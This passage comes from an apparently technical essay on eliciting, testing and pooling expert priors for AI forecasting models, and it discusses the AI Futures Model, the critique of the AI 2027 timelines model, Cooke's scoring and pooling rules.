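An expert who can't complete the second or third stage gets a prior based on past studies, truncated at the expert's maximum if they gave one.

Ren and colleagues define R as the ratio of the 97.5th percentile to the 2.5th, so τ = ln(R)/3.92, and they advise giving the expert this definition. Without it, an expert might answer 10 while picturing four actual companies. The highest and lowest of four draws are only about 2.06 standard deviations apart on average, so that answer implies a τ of about 1.1, but the formula would give 0.59.

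### Defaults, past studies and experts

A modeller who doesn't want to run an elicitation can use a default prior. In 2006 Andrew Gelman recommended a half-Cauchy prior for τ when there are few groups. It peaks at zero and has a very long upper tail, and the analyst chooses its scale. This *weakly informative* prior is meant to rule out absurd values without adding much information. It is usually safer than a practically flat prior, which Mikkola and colleagues advise against because it causes problems in the posterior.

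Past studies are a second source of priors. In 2012, Rebecca Turner and colleagues built one from meta-analyses in the Cochrane Database, a large collection of medical reviews. The table compares these options with a half-normal prior suggested in NICE guidance and an example elicitation from Ren and colleagues. All but the half-Cauchy were designed for medical effects measured as odds ratios.

| Prior for τ | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
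|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cauchy with scale 1 | 6% | 23% | 20% | 50% |
| Half-normal from NICE guidance (scale 0.32) | 25% | 64% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Turner and colleagues, from past studies | 12% | 63% | 18% | 7% |
| Elicited from an expert (example) | 3% | 87% | 10% | almost 0% |

At a τ of 1, the value for a group at the 97.5th percentile is 50 times the value for one at the 2.5th. The half-Cauchy puts half its probability on spreads at least that large, and data from four groups won't remove all of this tail. A smaller scale would shrink the tail, but choosing one is itself a judgement about the spread.

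For an ordinary drug trial, the prior from past studies seems the best starting point, because the new trial probably resembles some of the old ones. AI forecasting has no comparable collection of studies. Borrowing the medical numbers would be a mistake, because the NICE prior gives a 0.5% chance that τ exceeds 0.9, and τ is roughly 0.9 for the TasteVal tasks. For now, the remaining option is to elicit the prior from experts, ideally with the few known spreads included in the evidence dossier.

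### How much better is a top researcher?

The AI Futures Model includes a spread of this kind for human researchers' research taste. It assumes that taste is lognormal and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. That percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so the log standard deviation is ln(3.7)/3.09, or about 0.42. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.53, and a researcher at the 90th percentile has 1.7 times the median taste.

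A single ratio determines the width of the distribution but can't test its shape. In a lognormal, each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. The AI Futures Project checked this with a survey of 12 people, comparing the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top person is the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they are the best of 100. This supports the lognormal within the human range, though 12 answers are limited evidence. But the model applies the same rule to AI systems better than any human. A system nine standard deviations above the median would have 45 times the median researcher's taste, though the model also has a ceiling and slows growth before reaching it.

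Even a correct ratio can be used wrongly in the model. A company's taste is modelled as the average of its researchers' taste, which for this lognormal is only 1.09 times the median. One reader objected that the best researchers contribute more than an average implies, because they set the direction for everyone else. The modellers had meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time.

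In mid-2026 they revised the multiplier after seeing early TasteVal results. Lifland raised it from 3.7 to 4, Halstead chose 4.35, and Kokotajlo stayed at 4. They chose it alongside the slope of AI taste, which the model measures in human standard deviations. The speed at which AI taste grows therefore depends on the product of the slope and the log standard deviation:

| Forecaster | Top researcher relative to median | Log standard deviation | Slope of AI taste | Product, relative to first row |
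|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 3.7 | 0.42 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Lifland, after | 4 | 0.45 | 2.3 | 1.16 |
| Halstead | 4.35 | 0.48 | 2.69 | 1.44 |
| Kokotajlo | 4 | 0.45 | 3 | 1.51 |

Halstead and Kokotajlo disagree about both parameters but nearly agree on their product. If the elicitation treats the parameters separately, an expert who raises their estimate of how much human researchers differ will also raise the implied growth rate of AI taste, perhaps without meaning to. Asking directly about the growth of AI taste would be safer.

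TasteVal measures something close to that product. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled with every 4.6 points gained on Epoch's index, whereas Kokotajlo's parameters imply a doubling about every 8 points. When Jaffe and Sherburn put 4.6 into the AI Futures Model, the chance of a *taste-only singularity*, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last, rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. The 95% interval for 4.6 is 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's 8, so a proper Bayesian update would probably move the forecast less than simply substituting 4.6 does.

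The same experiment could also help estimate the human spread. TasteVal's 24 human experts each attempted a task, but the benchmark uses only the best attempt at each task. Comparing all the attempts within each task would give an estimate of the spread with 16 degrees of freedom, and an interval from about 0.74 to 1.5 times the estimate. This would be better evidence than a dozen opinions, even though luck would inflate the estimate and recruiting only experienced researchers would lower it.

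### What independence costs

Most procedures elicit one parameter at a time, and the simulation then draws each one independently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection. Modelers assume independence partly because it saves work. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to assess, which is 10 for five parameters and 45 for ten.

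Assuming that parameters are independent can make a forecast much too narrow. Suppose a model multiplies two lognormal parameters, each with a log standard deviation of 1. The variance of the product's logarithm is 1 + 1 + 2r, where r is the correlation between the two logarithms. If the logarithms are independent, the standard deviation is √2, and the product's 95th percentile is e^(1.645 × √2), or about 10 times its median. If they are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 2, and the 95th percentile is about 27 times the median.

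Weak correlations add up when there are many parameters. With ten independent parameters, each with a log standard deviation of 0.3, the 95th percentile of their product is 4.8 times the median. A correlation of 0.2 between every pair raises this to 14 times, though an expert might well dismiss 0.2 as negligible for any single pair.

When a forecast depends on the ratio of two parameters, a positive correlation between them narrows the distribution of that ratio. In the AI Futures Model, a taste-only singularity occurs if m, the number of doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute, exceeds h, a measure of how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose, using invented figures, that the median of m is 80% of the median of h and that both have a log standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of a taste-only singularity is then 38% if m and h are independent and 24% if their correlation is 0.8.

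A positive correlation between h and m is plausible because estimates of both depend on how fast software has improved. If software improved more slowly than the modellers think, each step of improvement took more research effort, which makes h higher, and came with a larger gain in taste, which makes m higher. Parameters can therefore be dependent in the modellers' beliefs even if neither affects the other.

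### Asking how parameters move together

Few people can judge a correlation coefficient directly, so a facilitator can instead ask a *conditional question*, giving the expert the value of one parameter and asking about another. Suppose an expert's median for the slope of AI taste is 2.3, with a log standard deviation of 0.4. The facilitator asks them to imagine that coding uplift grows at the 90th percentile of their own distribution, and the expert raises their median for the taste slope to 2.8. If both priors are lognormal, the correlation is r = ln(2.8/2.3)/(0.4 × 1.28), or about 0.38.

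METR's pilot survey used conditional questions about events rather than parameters. Superforecasters thought a threefold acceleration was more likely if AI outperformed humans at month-long projects. Their answers show dependence between the two events, but calculating a correlation would also require the probability they gave to the condition.

A *concordance probability* is the chance that, of two cases, the one that is higher on one quality is also higher on another. For example, if one AI system is better at coding than another, what is the chance that it also has better taste? An answer of 50% means no association. If the logarithms of the two qualities are jointly normal, an answer of p corresponds to a correlation of r = sin(π(p − ½)), so two in three means a correlation of 0.5. This works for qualities that vary between AI systems or researchers, because people have seen many pairs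 and they can check the answer against data. A parameter with only one true value gives the expert no pairs to compare, so the facilitator can instead ask, "If the first parameter turns out to be above your median, what is the chance that the second is above yours?" The same formula converts the answer to a correlation.

The modeller still has to combine the correlation with priors that may have quite different shapes, and can use a *copula* to do so. A copula is a joint distribution for percentiles. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes copulas for AI risk models and gives the result behind them, Sklar's theorem. Any joint distribution F can be written as

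F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

where F₁ to Fₙ are the distributions of the separate parameters and C is the copula. To use a Gaussian copula, the computer draws correlated normal numbers, converts each to a percentile, and looks up that percentile in the matching prior. The elicited priors stay exactly as they were, and only the way they move together changes.

The choice of copula matters most in the tails. If two parameters have a correlation of 0.5 and the first is above its 99th percentile, the chance that the second is too is about 13% with a Gaussian copula and 29% with a t copula with four degrees of freedom. No expert could tell from experience which figure is right, so a modeller estimating the probability of an extremely fast takeoff should run the model with both copulas.

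Asking about all 45 pairs is seldom realistic, and the answers may contradict each other. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has 0.9 with C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. An alternative is to name a common cause, such as the general pace of AI progress, and ask how strongly each parameter depends on it. That takes ten answers instead of 45 and can't produce a contradiction, but it misses any link that doesn't run through the common cause. Bayesian networks, which represent each variable as depending on a few others, can include such links, but the number of probabilities they need grows quickly. An event with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024. Jackson and colleagues also warn that modelling dependence may add new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. It is probably best to ask about the few pairs that a sensitivity analysis picks out.

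The AI Futures Project did something like this by imposing a correlation between the parameters for how quickly AI coding improves and those for how quickly AI taste improves. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, each doubling of research speed from taste alone takes less than about 70% as long as the one before in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff go together, because if AI takes longer to automate coding, companies will have built up far more computing power by then, which might make takeoff extremely fast. The imposed correlation also only partly explains the 35%, since some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. Rerunning the simulations with the correlation set to zero would separate its effect from that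 of these shared parameters.

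## Testing whether elicited priors can be trusted

Once a modeller has a prior for each parameter and some idea of how the parameters move together, the model can produce a forecast, even if the priors are poor. A modeller who calls a prior "validated" may mean any of four things, some of which are much easier to test than others.

| Property | Meaning | Test when nobody can observe the parameter |
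|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The prior states what the expert believes | Show the expert what the prior implies, or ask for the same belief in another way |
| Coherent | The expert's beliefs don't contradict each other | Check the arithmetic |
| Calibrated | Things to which the expert gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time | Only on other questions |
| Accurate | The prior gives a reasonable probability to the true value | None, except through the parameter's effect on something observable |

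A prior with all its probability on σ = 5 is probably a bad prior, even if it is coherent and faithful to the belief of an expert who is certain that σ is exactly 5.

Coherence is the easiest property to test. In METR's pilot survey, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration was 8%, or 18% if AI outperformed humans on month-long research projects. Anyone who gave both answers would contradict themselves if they also thought AI had more than a 44% chance of outperforming humans on such projects, because 44% of 18% is 8%. Asking for that probability as well would have revealed any such contradiction.

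Testing whether a prior is faithful to the expert's beliefs takes more work. Modellers can check this in the feedback stage of an elicitation session, or by asking for the same belief again some weeks later. They also test the procedure on a simulated expert by picking a prior, calculating the answers that someone with that prior would give, and checking whether the procedure recovers it. Finding out whether elicitation improves real models is much harder. Mikkola and colleagues point out that such a study would need many high-level experts, working with unfamiliar tools on models that can take months to build. They think this effort is one reason why few statisticians use elicitation routinely.

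### Seed questions and Cooke's scores

To test an expert's calibration, an analyst needs *seed questions*, whose answers the expert doesn't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. Seed questions for an expert on AI research might be about the average coding uplift in a company's next staff survey, or the result of an unpublished experiment.

A method that Roger Cooke set out in 1991 gives each expert two scores. The expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will lie below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Let pᵢ be these expected shares and sᵢ the actual shares over N questions. The calibration score is

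P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

where χ² has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the expected shares no better than this expert did.

If the four ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of ten true values, the sum is 2 × 0.1 × ln 2 + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and a chi-squared variable exceeds that 83% of the time.

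The information score rewards narrow ranges. It is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), averaged over the questions, where rᵢ is the share of a reference range that lies in each of the expert's four ranges. The reference range is slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers, and the analyst measures it on a logarithmic scale if the quantity could vary by large factors. In this invented example it runs from 1 to 1,000, and each expert's answers look the same for every question:

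| Expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | True values in each range | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 30, 300 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 15, 30, 60 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.14 | 0.002 |
| 1.5, 30, 600 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Cooke multiplies the two scores, and analysts can use the product as a weight when they combine several experts' answers. The expert who answered 15, 30 and 60 was the most precise, but only four of the ten true values fell inside that expert's ranges, which should have contained nine. The expert who answered 1.5, 30 and 600 gave very wide ranges, which hardly hurt the calibration score but left the answers with almost no information.

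With only ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth just 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of getting at least nine right. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is doubtful for AI, because if overall progress is faster than expected, most of the expert's estimates will be too low at once. If the errors on ten questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as informative as the average of two independent errors.

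### From seed questions to the parameter

Suppose an expert does well on the seed questions. To conclude that their prior for σ deserves trust, a modeller has to accept four premises:

1. The score reflects skill and not luck.
2. Answering the seed questions takes the same skill as estimating σ.
3. The expert takes as much care over a question that nobody will ever score.
4. Someone who is well calibrated over many questions is probably not far wrong about this one.

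There is good evidence that some people are skilled forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Tracking people's accuracy in that tournament identified forecasters who clearly beat the baselines, but the tournament had hundreds of questions on which to measure accuracy.

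The skill doesn't always carry over, even to other short-term questions. The same review describes contests in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and some results fell far into the upper tails of their distributions. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters, whose reputation comes mostly from geopolitics, kept underestimating progress. Feedback on the same kind of question seems to help more than a good record on another kind, but nobody can get feedback on their estimates of σ.

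The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to link forecasters' short-term accuracy with their long-term beliefs. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions could be scored, on subjects from renewable energy to AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. This evidence gives a modeller no strong reason to prefer either group. Even if short-term accuracy were closely linked to long-term forecasts, that would only show what accurate forecasters believe about the distant future, and those beliefs could still be wrong.

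The gap is wider for a counterfactual parameter. A question about next year's benchmark scores mostly tests whether someone can extend a trend. With computing power up 10-fold and labour up 8-fold, research effort is almost the same whether σ is 0.5 or 2, so two experts who disagree completely about σ could make the same short-term forecasts and get the same scores. The seed questions therefore identify σ as weakly as the data do.

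Better seed questions would be about small counterfactuals that somebody is about to test. Before a company cuts the computing power of a few randomly chosen teams, it could ask its researchers to predict how much those teams will slow down. METR has already compared developers' estimates of AI's effect on their speed with measurements in a randomised trial. An expert who accurately predicts the results of several such experiments has shown something close to the skill the forecast requires, though the forecast involves much larger changes.

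Scoring experts on seed questions can't test whether they take less care over questions that nobody will score. Even a perfectly calibrated expert's 90% ranges miss one time in ten, so a modeller with a single unobservable parameter can't tell whether the expert's range for it is one of the misses.

### Prior predictive checks

A *prior predictive check* tests the priors and the model together. The modeller draws parameters from the priors, runs the model, and compares the simulated data with real data or with what the expert finds plausible. A *prior-data conflict* occurs when the real data would have been very surprising under the priors. The usual measure is the probability, under the prior predictive distribution, of a result at least as extreme as the real one. The AI Futures Project encountered such a conflict in November 2026, when METR's figures implied an acceleration that had less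 than a 4% chance under the project's most aggressive parameters.

A posterior can look reasonable even when the expert's prior conflicts with the data. Suppose an expert's prior for coding uplift is lognormal with a median of 1.5 and a log standard deviation of 0.2, and a survey with the same log error finds an uplift of 4. The gap is ln(4/1.5)/√(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 3.5 standard deviations. If both distributions were right, a gap at least this large would have a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Combining them gives a posterior with a median of 2.4 and a 95% range from 1.9 to 3.2, which excludes both the expert's median and the survey's result. It would be better to find out which of them is wrong before combining them.

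Passing the check is little reason to trust a prior for a weakly identified parameter. In the example with two unknown numbers, priors centred on 50 and −50 predict a sum near 0, so a measured sum of 2 does not conflict with them, even if both are absurd.

In a *backcast*, the modeller runs the model backwards from today and compares the result with history. This is an easier test than a forecast if the modeller knew the history when choosing the parameters, but it can still catch serious mistakes, as it did in the model behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

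### The critique of the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published this model in April 2025 to forecast when AI could become a superhuman coder, able to match a leading company's best programmer at any coding task while being faster and cheaper. The simpler of its two versions started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It ran until the horizon reached the length needed for a superhuman coder. Lifland's median estimate of that length was ten years, and a colleague's was a month and a half. In over 40% of Lifland's simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

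In June 2025 titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, ran the equations of the AI 2027 timeline model backwards in time. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.1. For 2022, the same equations gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. But one of the forecasters had written in the model's appendix that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster in 2022–2024. The check showed, without any new data, that the model did not match its maker's beliefs.

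The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* explains that this was a bug. The code interpolated between today's factor, 1.1, and the factor for a superhuman coder, 8.5, so the halfway value was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Fixing the bug delayed the median date by nine months. Before looking at the new backcast, the group collected six people's estimates of how much earlier AI models had sped up research. The backcast roughly agreed with them. Those estimates were judgements too, so the agreement is better evidence that the model reflects people's beliefs than that it is accurate.

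titotal also objected that the accelerating curve always reaches infinity. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so by this rule its first doubling would take 16 years, and the curve would reach infinity after about 160 years. This seems a fair answer. But it means that the two parameters depend on each other, and anyone who changes only one of them gets nonsense.

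The 10% was a bigger problem because it is one of the most influential numbers in the model, and the original version gave it no uncertainty, which amounts to a prior of zero width. Lifland later estimated the difficulty of various doublings without knowing what the answers implied for the model. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, while comparing the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years implied 30%. No single percentage fits both, so this curve can't quite represent Lifland's beliefs. Lifland found no better curve that was equally simple, and chose 8% for the next model, partly because 30% fitted the past badly.

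Past data can't determine the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points, and they fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. Across six defensible curves, the predicted date for a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique, and its own backcasts didn't settle the question. Before the bug fix, steady exponential growth matched past time horizons better than accelerating growth did. After the fix, the accelerating curve matched much better, and the exponential curve missed the three earliest points.

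There are now some later data. According to Todd, the 80% time horizon reached three hours in April 2026, and in October a figure of about six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. If the horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025, and we leave out any speed-up from AI research, three simple curves give:

| Growth in time horizon | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 54 minutes | 2 hours |
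| Doubles every 4.5 months | 1.9 hours | 6.3 hours |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | 2.4 hours | 16 hours |

The older trend of doubling every seven months looks much too slow. The April figure is closest to the accelerating curve, while six hours in December would be closest to steady doubling every 4.5 months. By June 2027 the accelerating curve would reach 104 hours and the steady one 16 hours. That difference would be easy to see, but by then METR may no longer have tasks long enough to measure it.

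*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demands too close a match with past data in several places. That argument is reasonable for the time horizons, since there are few data points and the trend may have changed, but it doesn't excuse a model that contradicts its makers' own stated beliefs. The AI Futures Project says it would have caught the bug if it had run a backcast before publication, and admits that the good fit afterwards was largely luck.

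The changes, along with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the group itself, moved the median date under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group still defends its heavy weight on accelerating growth, and argues that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That may be true, but users can hardly correct for the model's flaws if nobody has looked for them.

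### How elicited inputs have fared

In a few cases, forecasters' values for a model's inputs can be compared with later evidence. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts until October 2022. Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared some of these forecasts with the default inputs of Epoch's 2023 Direct Approach model. One input was the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, measured in orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude.

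| Source | Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | The same as a factor | Compute cost of the largest training run | Yearly growth in that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 1.2 to 1.6 | $35 million in 2024 | 6.4% to 11% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 1.4 to 1.7 | $60 million in 2024 | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Epoch's defaults, 2023 | 0.21 to 0.65 | 1.6 to 4.5 | $60 million in 2023 | 34% to 91.4% |
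| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 0.78 | 6 | | |

These gaps compound quickly. Over three years, efficiency grows 5-fold at the experts' highest rate and 216-fold at a sixfold yearly gain. The Direct Approach model gave a median date for transformative AI of 2036 with Epoch's defaults, 2052 with the experts' inputs, and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Slower growth in spending contributed most to the delay, followed closely by slower algorithmic progress.

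The tournament's figures for algorithmic progress look far too low, partly because they are being used for a broader quantity than the one forecasters were asked about. The question was how much less computing power it would take to train a system to match a 2012 system at classifying images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Efficiency on that task had improved 44-fold in seven years, or 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, which is the top of the experts' range. Some forecasters gave lower figures because hardly anyone still seemed to be working on the record. That was a sensible reason to expect slow progress on ImageNet, but it had little to do with language models.

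The ranges aren't quite comparable either. Epoch's is an 80% interval, although another table in the same comparison gives it as 0.35 to 0.75. Hadshar derived the tournament's ranges by joining the groups' median low forecasts for 2024 and 2030, then doing the same with their high forecasts. This method doesn't give a true 90% interval for the growth rate. About a third of the "experts" on these questions specialised in neither AI nor existential risk in general. The sixfold estimate is also uncertain, since estimates of software progress depend heavily on statistical assumptions, but if it is right, it lies above Epoch's range too.

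The superforecasters' median forecast for spending in 2024 was well below Epoch's estimate of what the largest run in 2023 had cost. In a similar comparison with Cotra's biological anchors model, Hadshar found that some tournament forecasts were already inaccurate by 2023, although the forecasters made them two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date. The growth rates are harder to judge because the tournament's are averages from 2024 to 2050. Over those 26 years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 15, while 34% multiplies it by about 2,000. The slower average could still be right even if spending grows much faster at first.

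More recent forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too low. Todd's October 2026 scoring includes AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-class mathematical problem in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In August 2025 Todd also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the stated intervals, and the other two forecasts were much too slow.

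Other forecasters did better on shorter horizons. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60% against a result of 72.6%. The median was far off only on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, at 62% against 82%. These forecasts were made no more than a year ahead, which probably explains much of their success.

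Todd attributes the early misses mainly to doubt about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Because this one mistake affected several answers, they are weaker evidence than answers to the same number of independent seed questions. The misses are also hard to turn into better priors. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be too low because the forecaster underestimated spending, algorithmic progress or AI's help with research, and the scores alone can't be used to tell which. A modeller who raised σ in response would be guessing. Todd also finds that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. But the scenario was not a run of the timelines model, so its success is little evidence for the model's priors.

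### Scoring answers that nobody can check

When an outcome will become known, an analyst can encourage honesty by paying experts according to a *proper scoring rule*, which gives them their best expected score when they state what they really believe. One example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 90% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

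σ has no outcome to put into the formula, and neither does a question about a company with 30 fast copies of every employee, unless such a company comes to exist. An expert who knows this faces no penalty for answering carelessly or giving whatever answer suits them.

*Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting the median answer of another skilled group. If both groups have the same evidence and can't talk to each other, each group's best prediction of the other's answer should be its own careful estimate of the truth. The method works less well when forecasters can foresee the other group's bias. For example, a forecaster who had noticed that superforecasters underestimate AI would score better by repeating their mistake than by correcting it.

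It also requires people to know how their colleagues think. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers with subjective experience, based part of its participants' pay on how well they predicted their own group's answers. On a question about timing, AI research and policy experts put their group's median at 32% on average, when it was 50%. A payment rule that depends on such guesses adds a good deal of noise.

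Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, asks each respondent for their own answer and for the share of people they expect to give each answer. It then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The main part of the score is

ln(actual share who gave the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Suppose 40% of respondents say σ is above 1, but the predicted share was 25%. Each of these respondents scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The other 60% say σ is below 1, but the predicted share was 75%, so they each score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. A further term rewards respondents for predicting the shares accurately.

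The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes that σ is above 1 will usually expect that opinion to be more common than other people expect, so their honest answer is the one they expect to score best. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest, but the proof requires many respondents who start from the same prior and differ only in the evidence they have seen. With a dozen experts, one person's answer changes the share giving that answer by about eight percentage points. AI experts also seem to differ in much more than the evidence they have seen.

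Neither method can detect an error that everyone shares. A group of experts who all wrongly put σ at 2 could predict one another's answers perfectly.

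## Combining the priors of several experts

A simulation draws each parameter from one distribution, but a modeller who has questioned nine experts has nine distributions. The modeller can combine them with a formula, ask the experts to agree on one, or run the model separately for each expert. For a weakly identified parameter such as σ, the choice of method can affect the forecast as much as the experts' answers do.

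### Pooling rules

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the experts' probability densities. If expert i has the density fᵢ(θ) and the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pool is

f(θ) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(θ)

To draw a value from the combined prior, the computer picks an expert at random, using the experts' weights as probabilities, and then draws from that expert's prior.

The *logarithmic pool*, or log pool, is a weighted geometric mean:

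f(θ) = k × Π fᵢ(θ)^wᵢ

The constant k makes the total probability 1. If one expert gives a value a very low density, that alone can bring the pool's density there close to zero. *Quantile averaging* instead takes the average of the experts' 5th percentiles, the average of their medians, and so on.

Suppose two experts give lognormal priors for σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Both priors have a log standard deviation of 0.4, but their medians are 0.5 and 2. The first expert's 90% range is 0.26 to 0.97, so this expert thinks a shortage of chips would almost certainly hold research back. The second expert's range is 1.04 to 3.9, so this expert thinks enough labour could almost certainly make up for the shortage. Each expert gives only an 11% probability to values between 0.8 and 1.25.

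| Rule, with equal weights | Median σ | 90% range | Chance of 0.8 to 1.25 | Chance above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1 | 0.30 to 3.3 | 11% | 50% |
| Log pool | 1 | 0.52 to 1.9 | 42% | 50% |
| Averaging the quantiles of σ | 1.25 | 0.65 to 2.4 | 37% | 71% |
| Averaging the quantiles of ρ | 0.8 | 0.41 to 1.5 | 37% | 29% |

The linear pool has two peaks, one for each expert. The log pool is a single lognormal centred on 1, and it gives the most weight to values that neither expert thought likely. The last two rows apply the same rule to the same beliefs, since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, but σ is probably above 1 in one row and probably below 1 in the other. The linear and log pools avoid this problem because they give the same result on any scale.

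The linear pool and the log pool would give the same forecast for anything that depends only on whether σ exceeds 1, but different forecasts for the speed of research. In the earlier example, where labour grows 100-fold while computing power stays fixed, the linear pool gives a 29% chance that research effort rises between 3-fold and 25-fold, while the log pool gives a 76% chance.

### Expert statements as data, and agreed priors

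In the 1970s Peter Morris proposed treating experts' answers as data. The modeller starts with their own prior for σ and multiplies it, at each value of σ, by the probability that the experts would give those answers if that value were correct. To estimate this probability, the modeller has to judge how accurate the experts are and how far they share the same errors.

Suppose the modeller has no view about ln σ and treats the two medians as independent measurements, each with a log error of 0.4. The posterior is then centred on 1 with a log standard deviation of 0.28, and the chance of a value between 0.8 and 1.25 rises to 57%. But two such measurements would differ by a factor of four or more only 1.4% of the time, so the experts are probably either less accurate than they think or not measuring the same thing.

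Isabelle Albert and colleagues published a hierarchical version in 2012, in which experts differ by more than their stated uncertainty explains. If the modeller sets this extra spread to match the gap between the two medians, the log standard deviation becomes 0.69 and the 57% falls to 25%. Two experts are far too few to estimate the extra spread, so it needs its own prior, as does the spread between companies.

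Experts can also agree on a distribution themselves. Since people with different views may never fully agree, experts using the SHELF procedure judge what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) adds that a group with two rival hypotheses may prefer to produce two distributions. This might be the most informative outcome for the σ experts. An agreed prior has no guaranteed mathematical properties, but the experts have seen it and can object if it concentrates on values that none of them believes.

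### What each rule preserves

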